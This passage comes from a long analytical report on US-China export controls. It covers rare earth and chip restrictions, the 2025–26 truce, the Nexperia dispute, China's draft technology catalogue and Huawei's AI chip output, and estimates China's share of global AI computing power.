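- The company had made a listed product with Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet-making.
- The export was itself a controlled Chinese item.

Japan and the Netherlands are both American allies, but a Japanese company selling a $50 magnet to a Dutch toolmaker would have had to apply to Beijing for permission if the magnet contained Chinese dysprosium worth 5 cents or more.

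Commentators compared this with the US foreign direct product rule, and the part about Chinese technology works similarly. The 0.1 per cent test is closer to the American *de minimis* rule, though the American threshold is usually 25 per cent.

MOFCOM also borrowed its targets from American policy. It said it would generally refuse applications for foreign military users and for companies on its control lists and their subsidiaries owned 50 per cent or more. It would review applications case by case when the rare earths were for logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, the equipment to make either, or AI with potential military uses. These thresholds resemble those BIS uses to define "advanced-node" chips.

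The rule would have been hard to enforce, because a customs officer in Rotterdam has no duty to ask for a Chinese licence and nobody can tell from a finished magnet who refined the dysprosium. MOFCOM's real power was its ability to cut off future supplies. A Japanese magnet maker that ignored the rule could have lost its Chinese dysprosium, just as a foreign toolmaker that ignores BIS could lose its American components. Both systems work only if the foreign company can't replace its supplier.

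### The 50 per cent rule and the truce

Ten days before MOFCOM's announcement, BIS had greatly extended its own controls with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. The rule applied Entity List restrictions to any company owned 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations. Until then, a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company could usually buy American goods freely if BIS had not listed it by name.

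BIS adds listed shareholders' stakes together. If SMIC owned 30 per cent of a Chinese toolmaker and Huawei owned 25 per cent, their combined 55 per cent would mean that an American supplier needed a licence. An exporter that knew of a listed shareholder but couldn't find out the size of its stake would have had to settle the question or apply for a licence. The rule made it harder to escape the list by setting up a new company, but it also required exporters to investigate the ownership of thousands of customers.

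The two governments then escalated quickly:

- **9 October 2025:** MOFCOM announced the rare earth measures. Chinese officials named the Affiliates Rule among their grievances.
- **10 October:** Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 per cent, as well as the software controls. China's competition regulator opened a case against Qualcomm.
- **30 October:** Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to step back.
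- **10 November:** The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls for the same period. China also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026.

China probably began drafting these controls before the Affiliates Rule, since such a detailed set would have been hard to write in the ten days that followed it. The 2024 regulations had already provided the legal basis, and officials seem to have had the measures ready when the rule gave them a suitable moment to act.

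The exchange was awkward for the United States because BIS had presented the Affiliates Rule as a way to close a serious security loophole, and the government then set it aside to protect the supply of magnets. The exchange also confirmed to China that threatening to restrict rare earth exports could change American export controls as well as tariffs.

Negotiators held an eighth round of trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026. Both sides then extended the suspensions of their measures past November, as the negotiators had agreed, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. It said that it had not yet considered public comments on the rule, so a revised version may follow. MOFCOM extended the pause on its October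 controls to the same date in a short statement that gave no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese licences for gallium and germanium (2023) | In force |
| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to US military users (December 2024) | In force |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
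| Chinese licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Chinese listings of American organisations from April 2025, including 16 on the export control list | Suspended for two months from 10 November 2026 |
| US Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese controls on five more rare earths, and the 0.1 per cent rule (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

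Trade can remain restricted even when export controls are suspended. Chinese exporters still have to apply to MOFCOM before they send dual-use items to the 16 US organisations covered by one suspension, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports. The April 2025 licensing rules also cover the rare earths most important for magnets, so China can slow those exports again without ending the truce.

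A two-month extension is too short for companies to plan around. A manufacturer needs years to find a source of dysprosium outside China, and an American exporter has to keep checking who owns its customers because the Affiliates Rule could return in January. The short extension suits negotiators better, since each side can still carry out its threat within weeks.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they were friendly in public but that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. BIS published its rule on remote access to chips the same day. The truce evidently covers particular measures and leaves both governments free to adopt new ones.

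### Nexperia

The Affiliates Rule also set off the most damaging dispute over a single chip company. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes simple components such as diodes and transistors. Most cost a few cents, and a modern car contains hundreds of them. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*.

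BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia was a separate company, so it could keep buying American goods until the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to it. According to Dutch court papers, American officials warned the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably need to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to win an exemption.

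On 30 September 2025, the day after the Affiliates Rule took effect, the Dutch economy minister issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that had never been applied in this way. The order let the minister block decisions by Nexperia that might threaten Europe's supply of chips, such as moving equipment or know-how abroad. The minister cited bad management at Nexperia and denied acting for the United States. At the request of Nexperia's other managers, the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, then suspended Zhang and put almost all of Wingtech's voting rights under independent administration.

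The American warning and the timing strongly suggest that the Affiliates Rule played a part. But American pressure is not the whole explanation, because the court heard evidence about Zhang's conduct and reached its own decision.

China responded on 4 October, when MOFCOM barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished components. Nexperia's factories in Germany and Britain made silicon wafers but sent most of them to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for cutting and packaging. This made the ban effective, because China could stop European chips from reaching European carmakers. The head of the Chinese unit told Yicai Global, in *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, that about 70 per cent of the company's shipments came from the Dongguan plant.

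Other companies make similar parts, but a carmaker has to test a replacement before using it, which often takes months. By late October, Honda had stopped production at a factory in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. The German supplier Bosch reduced working hours at one plant. The European carmakers' association warned that its members' assembly lines were close to stopping.

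After Trump and Xi met, MOFCOM began to exempt exports for civilian use from China's ban. On 19 November 2025 the Dutch government suspended its order, calling the suspension a gesture of goodwill. The ban had lasted about a month and helped pressure the Dutch government into suspending the order.

That did not return control of Nexperia to Wingtech, because the court's decision was separate from the minister's order and stayed in force. In late October 2025 the Dutch side had also stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the Chinese unit had not paid for them. Each side then started to replace what the other had supplied. The Chinese unit found wafers in China, and the Dutch side is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

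The company has in effect split, which has hurt both parts financially. Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for 2025, more than half of its annual revenue, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026.

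Courts in the two countries have issued conflicting decisions. Wingtech sued in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan and the return of control, and the court froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets. Nexperia says it has sued in Amsterdam for $2 billion, accusing Wingtech and the Chinese units of building a competing supply chain. Wingtech rejects the claim and said in early November that it had not received a formal summons (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026).

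On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to drop some of its Chinese claims and not to obstruct Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that, according to Wingtech, the fines could reach €300 million. The ruling also lets the court-appointed officials look for investors. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and only a minority stake in the rest. The officials deny preparing to sell a majority stake or divide the company. Wingtech plans to appeal.

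The export ban worked as retaliation against the Dutch government but not against the court. Carmakers also learned from it that a part worth a few cents can depend on a single Chinese plant, which gives them a reason to pay for a second supplier. The tactic may therefore be less effective if China repeats it with another company.

### The draft technology catalogue of October 2026

China's mineral controls depend on its dominance in refining, while its latest proposal would protect technologies in which Chinese companies have become strong. On 16 October 2026, MOFCOM and the science ministry published a draft revision of the export catalogue that would add 40 technologies, prohibiting the export of 14 and restricting the export of 26. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 23 of them concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.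 The public had until 15 November to comment, and the revision was still a draft in early December.

The additions in chips and AI include:

| Technology | Proposed status |
|---|---|
| Core technology of large AI models trained on sensitive national data | Prohibited |
| AI agents for defence, core government work and critical infrastructure | Prohibited |
| AI models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading abilities | Restricted |
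| Design of 2.5D and 3D AI chips | Restricted |
| 3D flash memory | Restricted |

A company can't legally export a prohibited technology. To export a restricted one, it needs preliminary approval before serious negotiations and a licence after signing a contract.

China has a clear reason to control exports of packaging design, since Chinese companies rely on packaging to make up for older fabrication processes and officials don't want to give away what those companies learn. MOFCOM also had to avoid hurting Chinese chip designers, who send their designs abroad when a foreign foundry makes their chips. The draft therefore offers easier treatment, possibly including automatic licences, for overseas fabrication and for computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad. However, the American rule of November 2026 has since closed most foreign foundries to these designers.

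Under the draft, whether a Chinese licence is needed for an AI model depends on how the foreign customer gets access to it. A bank in Singapore could use a Chinese model through an app or over the internet without a licence, but if it wanted a restricted model on its own servers, the developer might need one. MOFCOM is content for foreigners to use Chinese models remotely, although BIS worries about Chinese companies using American chips that way. Both positions are consistent with each government's interests, since remote users of a model never receive its parameters.

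Chan (2026) notes in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters. The draft excludes technology that is already public, so it would not cover a model whose parameters anyone can download. The requirements for publishing a new model are less clear. MOFCOM lists open-source AI among the exports that could qualify for easier treatment, which suggests that some releases might still need an automatic licence.

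### Registration, and what foreign licensees could lose

Since 16 October, before the catalogue was final, exporters have had to use MOFCOM's online system to register exports of the technologies listed in the draft. The duty covers sales of technology, licences to use it abroad, and changes in who owns or controls it, including exports that were already under way. Registration does not appear to require MOFCOM's consent, but it lets officials see which foreign companies rely on each technology before they decide what to restrict.

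Flash memory is the clearest example. YMTC makes memory cells on one wafer and their control circuits on another, then joins the two with hybrid bonding. Samsung and SK Hynix have reportedly licensed YMTC's patents on this method for future products. According to Downing (2026), *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing*, the draft rule would require Chinese approval for exports of the bonding technology and also extends to DRAM. It would not cover finished chips or solid-state drives, so YMTC's ordinary customers would see no change.

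Patents are public, so Samsung's engineers can read YMTC's whatever MOFCOM decides. A licensee buys the right to use the invention without being sued, often together with unpublished advice on making it work. If MOFCOM refused an export licence, Samsung could lose that advice and face a lawsuit from YMTC, or have to design around the patents. Existing agreements may be safer than new ones, but a patent licence runs for years, and it is unclear whether officials would treat one signed before October as a completed export.

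MOFCOM says the revision is routine and does not target any country, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). This claim has some support, since the ministry has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, the draft applies to every destination, and the solar and biomedical items have little to do with the chip dispute. But a rule that names no country can affect some countries far more than others. The Dutch and Japanese rules on chipmaking equipment do not name China either. The main foreign users of flash memory bonding are in South Korea, and MOFCOM can decide each application according to its relations with the applicant's government.

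### Antitrust cases and the June 2026 listings

China can also put pressure on American chip companies through competition law, because mergers between companies with large sales in China need Chinese approval. Intel abandoned its purchase of the Israeli foundry Tower in August 2023 when that approval did not arrive in time, and paid Tower $353 million. A delay past the contract's deadline has the same result as a refusal.

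The Qualcomm case of October 2025 concerned its purchase of Autotalks, an Israeli maker of chips that let cars communicate. The Chinese regulator said Qualcomm had completed the deal without notifying it, despite being told to. Both this and Nvidia's alleged failure to keep its promises over Mellanox may be genuine breaches. But the regulator announced the Qualcomm case one day after the rare earth controls, and the Nvidia finding during trade talks. The White House later said that China had agreed, as part of the November 2025 truce, to end its investigations of American chip companies. Governments don't usually trade away ordinary competition cases, so both sides seem to have regarded these as bargaining tools.

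The truce did not prevent new listings. On 22 June 2026 MOFCOM put 10 American organisations on its export control list, in response to the Pentagon adding more Chinese firms to its list of military companies. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) names mostly defence contractors and drone makers, such as Oshkosh Defense and Red Cat. No one in any country may supply them with dual-use items of Chinese origin. On the same day, China barred 46 American firms from government procurement, as Tao and Qi (2026) reported in *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*.

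None of the 10 is a major chip company, and most probably had little business in China to lose. MP Materials and USA Rare Earth matter more strategically because they are trying to build an American supply of magnets. Denying them Chinese dual-use items, which can include processing equipment, can make it slower and more expensive for the United States to end its dependence on Chinese rare earths.

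## How far domestic production and other supply have offset the controls

Retaliation can persuade the United States to suspend a rule, but Chinese developers still have to get their computing power from Chinese factories, from chips that companies stockpiled before a control took effect, or from foreign chips that they smuggle or rent. In 2026 the Chinese delivery company Meituan disclosed that it had trained a very large AI model entirely on domestic processors. Yet Huawei, China's biggest supplier, was on course that year to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia.

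### Money, purchasing rules and stockpiles

The main state investor in chips is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. The government set it up in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, added about 204 billion in 2019, and raised another 344 billion (about $47 billion) in May 2024. The fund buys stakes in companies such as SMIC and YMTC, helping them build factories that private investors would consider too risky. Newer funds also cover other technologies. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* describes a national venture capital fund of around $138 billion for AI, chips and quantum computing, alongside many funds run by provinces and state companies.

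Money doesn't guarantee customers. Left to themselves, Alibaba would mostly buy Nvidia's processors and SMIC would mostly buy American machines, because they work better. So officials also steer demand, and they have gone further than the data-centre ban and the purchase quotas for AI chips:

- In December 2025 Reuters reported that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers. Officials had not published the requirement and were relaxing it for advanced production lines, where Chinese machines were often not good enough.
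- Since January 2026, domestic products have had a 20 per cent price advantage when government bodies compare bids.
- Some local governments have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips, according to the *Financial Times*. This partly compensates operators for the extra power that the chips need.

Companies also stockpile before new American controls take effect, since drafting a control and discussing it with allies often takes months and news of it usually leaks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing power, estimates that Chinese firms had collected more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks by the time BIS restricted exports of HBM in December 2024. That was enough for 1 million to 2 million of Huawei's Ascend processors. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have spent billions of dollars stockpiling Nvidia chips, according to TechCentral.

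These stocks make a control's effect hard to judge in its first year or two. Researchers who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best processor at the time, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so Huawei's output in 2025 owed less to domestic production than it appeared. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpiled memory in 2026.

### Russia's parallel imports

Russia responded to the export controls of 2022 mainly by making it easier to import. A trademark owner can normally stop other companies from importing its goods, even genuine ones. On 29 March 2022 the Russian government let its industry ministry list products that would lose this protection. The first list took effect in May and included many brands of electronics and machinery. A law passed in June protected importers from trademark claims.

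A Russian company can therefore buy American servers from a trader in Hong Kong and sell them openly in Moscow. The trader may still be breaking American export law, which a Russian decree can't change, and the manufacturer won't provide repairs or software updates.

The scheme has kept goods coming, but Russian buyers pay more for them. The Kyiv School of Economics calculated that Russia's imports of "battlefield goods" in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 per cent below their pre-sanctions level. Bank of Finland economist Simola (2025) found that Chinese exporters raised their prices for controlled goods by 87 per cent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, and by 9 per cent for other buyers.

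Buying through traders would not work nearly as well for China. Russian weapons mostly use ordinary chips that distributors sell by the million, and a trader can ship a box of them without attracting attention. China wants hundreds of thousands of AI processors a year, as well as the machines and engineers to make its own, and it has domestic chipmakers worth protecting.

### What Huawei and its rivals make

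Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend processors in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. The second figure matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei itself expected. Epoch AI built it up from the memory that Huawei could obtain:

| Processor | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
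| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the processors would therefore depend on foreign memory, and half would have no HBM at all.

Researchers compare chips in "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's computing power by that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's 1.5 million processors come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 5.9 million come to 23 million, because each is much more powerful than Huawei's. Epoch AI's estimates have a wide margin of error, but even at the extremes Huawei's output by this measure is at most 6 per cent of Nvidia's.

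Other Chinese companies add a little more. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the largest after Huawei are Alibaba's chip unit T-Head (about 470,000 processors sold to date), Baidu's Kunlunxin (200,000), Cambricon (170,000) and Hygon (160,000). Together, these million processors equal about 167,000 H100s. Developers also can't easily combine chips from different makers. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, points out that the chips use different software, links and number formats, so a large training run needs thousands from one maker.

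In September 2026, Huawei put off plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

### An Ascend beside an H200

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 12,000 | about 8,000 | about 8,000 | about 15,800 |
| Memory (GB) | 128 | 128 | 144 | 141 |
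| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,200 | 1,600 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Logic dies (mm²) | two of about 665 | two of about 400 | two of about 400 | one of 814 |

Huawei's 950DT, due at the end of 2026, has half the computing power of Nvidia's H200, five-sixths of its memory bandwidth and slightly more memory, though Epoch AI expects most of the first units to carry only 96 gigabytes. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and an H200 costs $27,000, the H200 provides almost 50 per cent more computing power per dollar and the 950DT about 10 per cent more bandwidth per dollar. All of these Ascend chips have a TPP far above 4,800, so they would need an American licence if they were American products.

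Huawei's newer chips have weaker specifications than the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because it now depends much more on SMIC, and large dies are more likely to contain a defect. But the 950 series can work directly with the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek uses for training, and Cunningham estimates that the 950DT needs a third as much energy as the 910C to produce the same text.

The gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips is wider in training. Cunningham concludes that one GB300, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, can do the work of about three Huawei 950DTs when running a finished model but of eight to ten when training one. In a training run, a single slow machine can hold up thousands of others. Nvidia's software is also much more mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went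 back to Nvidia.

Huawei has responded by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 processors in Nvidia's standard system, and Huawei planned to ship a system with 8,192 at the end of 2026. In the larger system, messages between distant chips pass through shared connections that can become congested. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how much this affects performance.

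### Memory limits output for now

SMIC doesn't publish the capacity of its most advanced lines or their yield, the share of chips that work. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that close to 40 per cent of Huawei's latest AI processors worked, twice the share of a year earlier. Outsiders estimate SMIC's advanced capacity at tens of thousands of wafers a month, though Huawei's phone processors use much of it.

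A rough calculation suggests that this is enough to make the 1.07 million processors of the 950 series that Epoch AI expects in 2026. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. With a yield of 40 per cent, 56 would work, enough for 28 processors with two dies each. SMIC would therefore need about 38,000 wafers over the year, or 3,200 a month. Even if the yield were only 20 per cent, it would need about 6,400 a month.

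HBM is much scarcer. CXMT had set aside about 5,000 wafers a month for it at the end of 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that a memory wafer takes five months to become part of a finished processor, so most of the growth in 2026 will reach processors in 2027. Huawei also has to share CXMT's HBM with Cambricon, Alibaba and others.

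Even the estimate for 2026 may be too high. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, though Huawei was shipping some under its own name without saying who had made it. The lack of volume production is hard to reconcile with 240,000 processors carrying Chinese HBM, unless most came at the very end of the year.

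If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI estimates that its output would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's. That figure leaves out chips like the 950PR, which use slower memory and make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. Huawei's published plans don't include more of them, but it could change those plans if HBM stayed scarce.

By 2028 the weakness of each Huawei chip would matter more. Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's supply of Chinese-made HBM, down from 73 times, but its processors would do nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from 2.7 times. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20 per cent more. Huawei plans to get around this by stacking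 layers of logic, but the first Ascend built this way is due in 2030.

SMIC can't make much more advanced chips without better lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI also doubts that China will have its own advanced machines before 2030. China is closer to producing its own immersion DUV machines. SMIC was testing one in 2025, but a factory needs hundreds of reliable ones before it can stop depending on ASML.

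In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least 13 times Huawei's 2026 output. This growth matters if the concern is what China can do with the chips and not just how it ranks.

### How much computing power China has

Recent estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5 to 21 per cent, largely because they count different things:

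| Estimate | What it counts | Method | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies bought legally | Company accounts and analysts' figures | Just over 5% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones | Customs and production records | About 10% |
| ChinaTalk | Chips in China, including smuggled ones, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Adds up every source of supply | About 14% |
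| Wu Hequan, September 2026 | "Computing capacity" | Not stated | 21% |

The first estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and the second from its *Geopolitics of AI*, which puts the United States at 72 per cent.

ChinaTalk arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents and is 90 per cent confident that the true figure is between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. It has four parts:

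- 460,000 from legal purchases of foreign chips
- 452,000 from smuggled chips, where Epoch AI has a higher estimate of 660,000
- 904,000 from Chinese-made chips
- 1,026,000 from chips that Chinese companies use remotely

The last part is the least certain. ChinaTalk set a plausible range for each known group of foreign data centres, added an allowance for undiscovered ones, and drew random values from those ranges 200,000 times, so the result depends on how accurate the ranges are. A companion article also estimated roughly 2.8 million, working backwards from how much computing Chinese models need.

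Epoch AI estimates the world's total at about 20 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's count of legally purchased chips and Huawei chips comes to nearly 6 per cent of that total, close to Epoch AI's April estimate. Its count of everything except rented chips comes to 9 per cent, close to Epoch AI's October estimate. The three estimates therefore mostly agree when they count the same things. The match with the April estimate is weak evidence, because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI. The match with the October estimate is better evidence, because customs records are a separate source.

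*China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that Wu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave his figure at a conference, along with 46 per cent for the United States. He was probably including ordinary servers, which American export rules barely restrict. China's National Data Administration counted only AI computing and put it at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, according to *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (Global Times, 2026). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. If the agency counted 16-bit operations, as Chinese officials often do, this equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

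Rented chips make up more than a third of ChinaTalk's total, and BIS left them almost unregulated until November 2026. If the new rule on remote access works as intended, it could therefore remove more computing power than Huawei adds in a year.

China's data centres are also smaller than America's. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia could hold Ascend chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate is based on how much power the buildings could use, judging by the number of cooling units in satellite images. The site is one of the largest in China but has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

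### What the controls cost companies

Most of the careful economic research covers earlier controls. In a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani and colleagues (2024) used supply-chain records to identify American companies whose Chinese customers had been placed on a US export control list. Around each announcement, these suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent more than the wider market would have predicted, which cost shareholders around $130 billion in total. The suppliers also lost revenue, cut staff, and dropped some Chinese customers that were not on any list. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers had made up for these losses with customers elsewhere.

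Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may have been reacting to the trade war in general. The study also covers many industries besides chips, and it can't measure the value of any security the controls provided.

Nvidia's sales show why these findings may not apply to AI chips. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, Nvidia sold no H20s in China, and its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Yet its revenue from data-centre processors was 50 per cent higher than a year earlier. When other customers are waiting for every chip that TSMC can make, a lost Chinese order costs Nvidia much less than it seems to.

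Han, Jiang and Mei (2024) used patents to measure how closely Chinese and American technology were linked in each field. In fields where those links had weakened, Chinese companies filed more patents but were less productive and had lower market values. This fits the idea that companies cut off from foreign technology do more of their own research but get less for their money. However, the finding is a correlation, and most of the data predate the 2022 chip controls. Chinese officials have also rewarded companies for filing patents, so more patents doesn't necessarily mean better research.

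Market shares have changed more than anything else. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the two companies were set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected Chinese chips to take almost all of that market. American controls alone do not explain this change, because Chinese officials were also blocking Nvidia's chips. Domestic sales shares also exclude chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad, most of which are Nvidia's.

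### How far Chinese models trail

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models at least several months behind the best American ones. The website *US vs China* cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, in which the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. That comparison is based on a site where people vote for the better of two answers, so it is a poor measure of how well models do difficult work that takes hours. It also leaves out unreleased models.

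RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that the gap between models can be small even when the gap in computing power is large. Training one model takes a small part of a country's chips. Cunningham estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents could do that in less than a day if they could all work on it at once. Developers need the rest of their computing power to serve customers and run experiments, which can use several times as much computing as the final training run.

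Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips and never had to repeat part of the training. Cunningham checked the claim against the size of the model and the amount of training text, and calculated that the final run would have taken about 33 days on chips like Huawei's older Ascend 910B. He considers this plausible, though Meituan didn't publish how long the run took or how often machines failed. LongCat 2.0 performs about as well as the cheaper American models. A K3-sized training run would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's new 950DTs, compared with around five days on the same number of Nvidia's GB300s.

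Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, not money, was his company's problem. In a leaked talk with investors in July 2026, he reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei processors, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. In its December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model had narrower general knowledge than its American rivals because it had done less training. A month later Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) found other Chinese technology leaders similarly cautious.

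Optimistic assessments of China's chip supply tend to come from Huawei. One of its executives said in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs, and its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said there was "no need to worry" because Huawei could combine its chips into clusters. Huawei sells these chips, so the companies that have to train models on them are probably more reliable sources. But those companies also have a reason to complain about Huawei's chips, because Chinese officials decide how many Nvidia H200s each of them may buy.

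Chinese developers also have less money. Brookings notes that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Even without export controls, Chinese companies would have fewer chips than American companies, so the controls can explain only part of the gap between the two countries' models.

### What military purchasing records show

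Chinese public tenders give a glimpse of whether the controls keep advanced chips away from the military, as American officials intend.

Fedasiuk and colleagues (2022), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined Chinese military purchasing records from 2020, before the controls on AI chips. They found 24 contracts that mentioned such chips and identified 97 individual chips. Nearly all were designed by American companies such as Nvidia and Intel. They found no order for a high-end Chinese AI chip.

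The controls did not stop Chinese state bodies from buying restricted Nvidia chips. In January 2024 Reuters found more than 100 tenders in which they had bought the A100 after the United States restricted it. The Harbin Institute of Technology, which is on the Entity List, bought six to train a model, and a military unit in Wuxi asked for three A100s and an H100. In an October 2026 tender, Northwestern Polytechnical University named a supplier for two H200s, which suggests that little has changed.

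All of these quantities are very small. A university lab can do useful research with six A100s but can't train anything like a leading model. The small quantities are roughly what one would expect if the controls restrict only large purchases. But the records can't establish this, because the Chinese military keeps its most sensitive purchases secret and published fewer tenders as foreign researchers began to read them. A tender also doesn't prove that the chips were delivered.

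The Chinese military may not need to buy many chips. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in purchasing records for the military and its suppliers. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, and a military unit can run one on Huawei's processors. The controls can still affect how good these models are by limiting the chips that civilian companies train them on. If the military relies on such models, the security case for the controls depends less on catching military buyers than on how much computing power reaches companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba.

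### Slowing China or speeding it up

Defenders of the controls say that they hold China back. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. Critics, including Jensen Huang and the Chinese government, reply that the controls have pushed China into building an industry that it would otherwise have neglected. If they are right, the big Chinese programmes should have begun after the American measures. Mostly they didn't:

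| Year | Chinese step | American step |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Founding of SMEE, which builds lithography machines | |
| 2008 | State research programme for chipmaking equipment | |
| 2014 | First Big Fund | |
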